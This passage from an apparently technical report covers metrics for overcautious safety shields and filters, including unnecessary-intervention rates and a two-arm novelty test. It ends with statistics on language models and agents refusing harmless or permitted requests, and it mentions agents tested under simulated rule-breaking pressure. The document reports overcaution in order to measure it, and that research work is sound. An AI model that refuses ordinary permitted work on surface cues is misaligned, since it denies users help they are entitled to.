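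The ratio also ignores the size of the changes. An agent that cuts cost by 2% and reward by 1% scores 2, while one that cuts cost by 90% and reward by 50% scores 1.8. In another task, two settings of ICRL both scored 1.06, although one cut cost by 55% and the other by 91%.

Any policy with no reward and no cost scores 1. The best ratios in PointGoal1 and CarButton1 were 0.38 and 0.68, so a policy that did nothing would have scored higher than every trained agent in both tasks. The researchers also compute a stricter version that penalizes agents whose results vary between training runs. This version does rank SafeQIL above ICRL in CarPush2, but doing nothing would still score 1 and beat every trained agent in three of the four tasks.

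A tester can avoid these problems by reporting reward and cost separately, with the null policy as an extra row.

### Interventions that were not needed

The easiest figure to collect for a shield is the intervention rate, which *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines as the average share of steps at which the policy proposes an action the shield does not allow. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares shields by the share of actions they allow and the resulting safety. But neither figure shows whether a shield intervenes often because the policy is dangerous or because the shield is overcautious.

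A more informative measure counts how many interventions replaced a harmless action:

unnecessary share = (all interventions − necessary interventions) / all interventions

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) calls an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation. Its method, Aegis, replaces a network's command with that of a simple controller when the two commands differ by more than a threshold. To choose the threshold, Aegis minimizes

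ln(V + 1) − N / (I + 1)

where V is the number of violations, N the number of necessary interventions and I the number of all interventions. The researchers tested it on eight simulated control systems, with 1,000 runs for each. Without a shield, an average of 79 runs per system broke the safety limits. Aegis and an older shield both prevented every violation, but Aegis intervened 313 times on average and the older shield 473 times. The share of necessary interventions was also 10.2% higher with Aegis.

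To find which interventions were necessary, a tester should replay the original action from the moment of each intervention, as a simulator could do for the insulin shields. Comparing whole runs with and without the shield doesn't work, because the first intervention changes the system's path and may lead to dangers that never arose in the run without the shield.

The result depends on what happens after that action. Suppose a car is approaching a wall, and its policy would never brake. If the replay continues with the policy, the car crashes and the intervention counts as necessary. If the replay instead brakes after one more step and the car stops in time, the shield could have waited. Mootz and colleagues use the second method, labelling an action safe if the ball touches nothing during the action or while braking afterwards. This method suits a shield that checks every step, because it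 can still intervene at the next one. Where outcomes are partly random, the tester has to replay each action many times and compare the share of harmful outcomes with the risk that the designers accept.

The share of refusals that are unnecessary also depends on how common danger is. In the maze data, about 168 of every 1,000 actions were dangerous. The better learned filter refused about 165 of them and 134 of the 832 safe actions, so about 45% of its refusals were unnecessary. If only 10 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, about 94% of its refusals would be unnecessary. It would refuse 16% of safe actions in both cases, so that rate is easier to compare across settings. The filter that could not detect the block refused 30% of safe actions.

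A similar measure works for text generators. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a filter that estimates, as a language model writes, the probability that the finished text will be safe. The filter blocks a continuation if this probability falls below a threshold c. An intervention is unnecessary if the text would have been safe without it, and the paper proves a limit on how often the filter intervenes on such texts. Raising c increases safety but causes more unnecessary interventions.

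### Overcaution that the filter cannot avoid

Some needless refusals come from what a filter can observe. Mootz and colleagues sort similar situations and actions into cells and define

overlap = safe actions in cells that also contain a dangerous action / all safe actions

Suppose one cell holds three safe actions and one dangerous action, and another holds seven safe actions. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the whole first cell to block the dangerous action, so it loses three of the ten safe actions. This 30% is the overlap, and the researchers prove that no such filter can refuse fewer safe actions without accepting a dangerous one from the data.

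The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's summary and 44–46% for the network trained to recognise danger. These figures depend on the size of the cells, and with twice as many cells, the danger network's overlap fell to 37%. Real filters can also distinguish actions within a cell, so the overlap helps to compare sources of information but doesn't predict how often a finished filter will refuse.

### A test for new situations

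All these measures can miss overcaution in new situations if the tester uses only familiar ones. A direct test needs two groups, or arms: situations that are new and dangerous, and situations that are new and harmless. The score is

score = share held back when new and dangerous − share held back when new and harmless

Holding back may mean stopping, slowing down, asking for help or refusing. Statisticians judge medical tests by the same kind of difference, called Youden's index. The table shows four invented systems.

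| System | Holds back, familiar | Holds back, new and dangerous | Holds back, new and harmless | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always waits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Stops at anything new | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Usefully cautious | 0% | 90% | 20% | 70 |

Familiar situations can't replace the harmless arm. If they did, the system that stops at anything new would score 100, even though it can't distinguish danger from novelty. The digit agent would score 86 for the clothing images by this method, but its tests included no harmless new images, such as digits in an unusual style. The driving agent's tests also lacked a harmless arm, which might contain harmless painted marks on the road.

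The arms should also be equally new, or the system may respond to the difference in novelty. Matched pairs help. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, goal and action, and moved only the block, so that the action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter that used the planner's summary refused both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116. It therefore stopped 81% of both the dangerous and the safe actions, for a score of 0. The filter with the danger network made the right decision in both scenes of 86% of the pairs, so its score was at least 72.

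The filters had trained on scenes like these. The matched pairs and the replayed actions come from published work. This report builds on them to propose that both arms be new, but this proposal has not been validated as a standard test.

A tester should report both shares as well as the score, because shares of 60% and 10% give the same difference as shares of 95% and 45%. Small tests are also imprecise. With 100 independent situations in each arm, the score of 70 in the table would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Where holding back can do harm, as with insulin, the tester has to count how often the system chose a safe action in each arm rather than how often it did nothing.

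### Needless refusals by language models

Researchers use a similar paired design to test whether language models refuse harmless requests. The results show how a harmless arm works in practice, but they are not evidence about loose bounds, because training a model to refuse involves no formal safety bound.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process (stop a program), which a model may refuse to answer because the request contains the word "kill". Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast a question about shooting a person with one about where to shoot a good photo. They found that stock refusal phrases in the training data teach models to rely on such surface cues. Training on the reasons for a refusal, without the stock phrases, reduced needless refusals and kept safety at a similar level.

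Two benchmarks from 2024 made this kind of test common. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, pairs safe requests with unsafe ones of similar form. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, collects harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

The resemblance matters because harmless cases must share the feature that might trigger the caution, just as they must share novelty in the two-arm test. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports two defences against misuse that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions on science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. A test with only ordinary questions would have missed nearly all of this overcaution.

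Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, most of them fairly old:

over-refusal rate = P(refuses | harmless request)

harmful compliance rate = P(gives an unsafe answer | harmful request)

Across the models, the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of answering harmful ones unsafely had a correlation of −0.03, so a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests was almost unrelated to its safety. On OR-Bench, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones.

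Newer benchmarks extend the design to agents and speech. In *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), agents work through long tasks with software tools while a simulated user tries to make them break a rule. Each prohibited task has a "safe twin", a closely matched task that the rules permit. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Carried out the prohibited task | Refused the safe twin |
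|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 29% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 32% |

The two least safe models here also refused the most permitted tasks, so frequent refusal did not make them safe. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than Llama-3.3-70B on prohibited tasks but refused nearly twice as many safe versions of those tasks, so the choice between them depends on how harmful the prohibited actions are.

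Needless refusal is more common in some models that accept spoken input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless spoken requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The rates changed noticeably with the model's general instructions, so testers have to report those instructions with their results.

Testers also have to check that the supposedly harmless requests are harmless. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a set of training requests that only sound dangerous, in 18 categories such as figures of speech and words with two meanings. The paper first removes requests that a separate safety model judged harmful, then those for which the model being trained gave no verified helpful answer. The second filter may be useful for training data, but in a test it would remove the needless refusals that the tester wants to count.

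Averages can hide overcaution towards particular groups. Hasan and Biswas found that, on a hate speech test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless requests overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A robot that holds back in 10% of harmless new situations could be holding back in every one that involves a wheelchair. A tester should therefore break down results from the harmless arm by type of situation.
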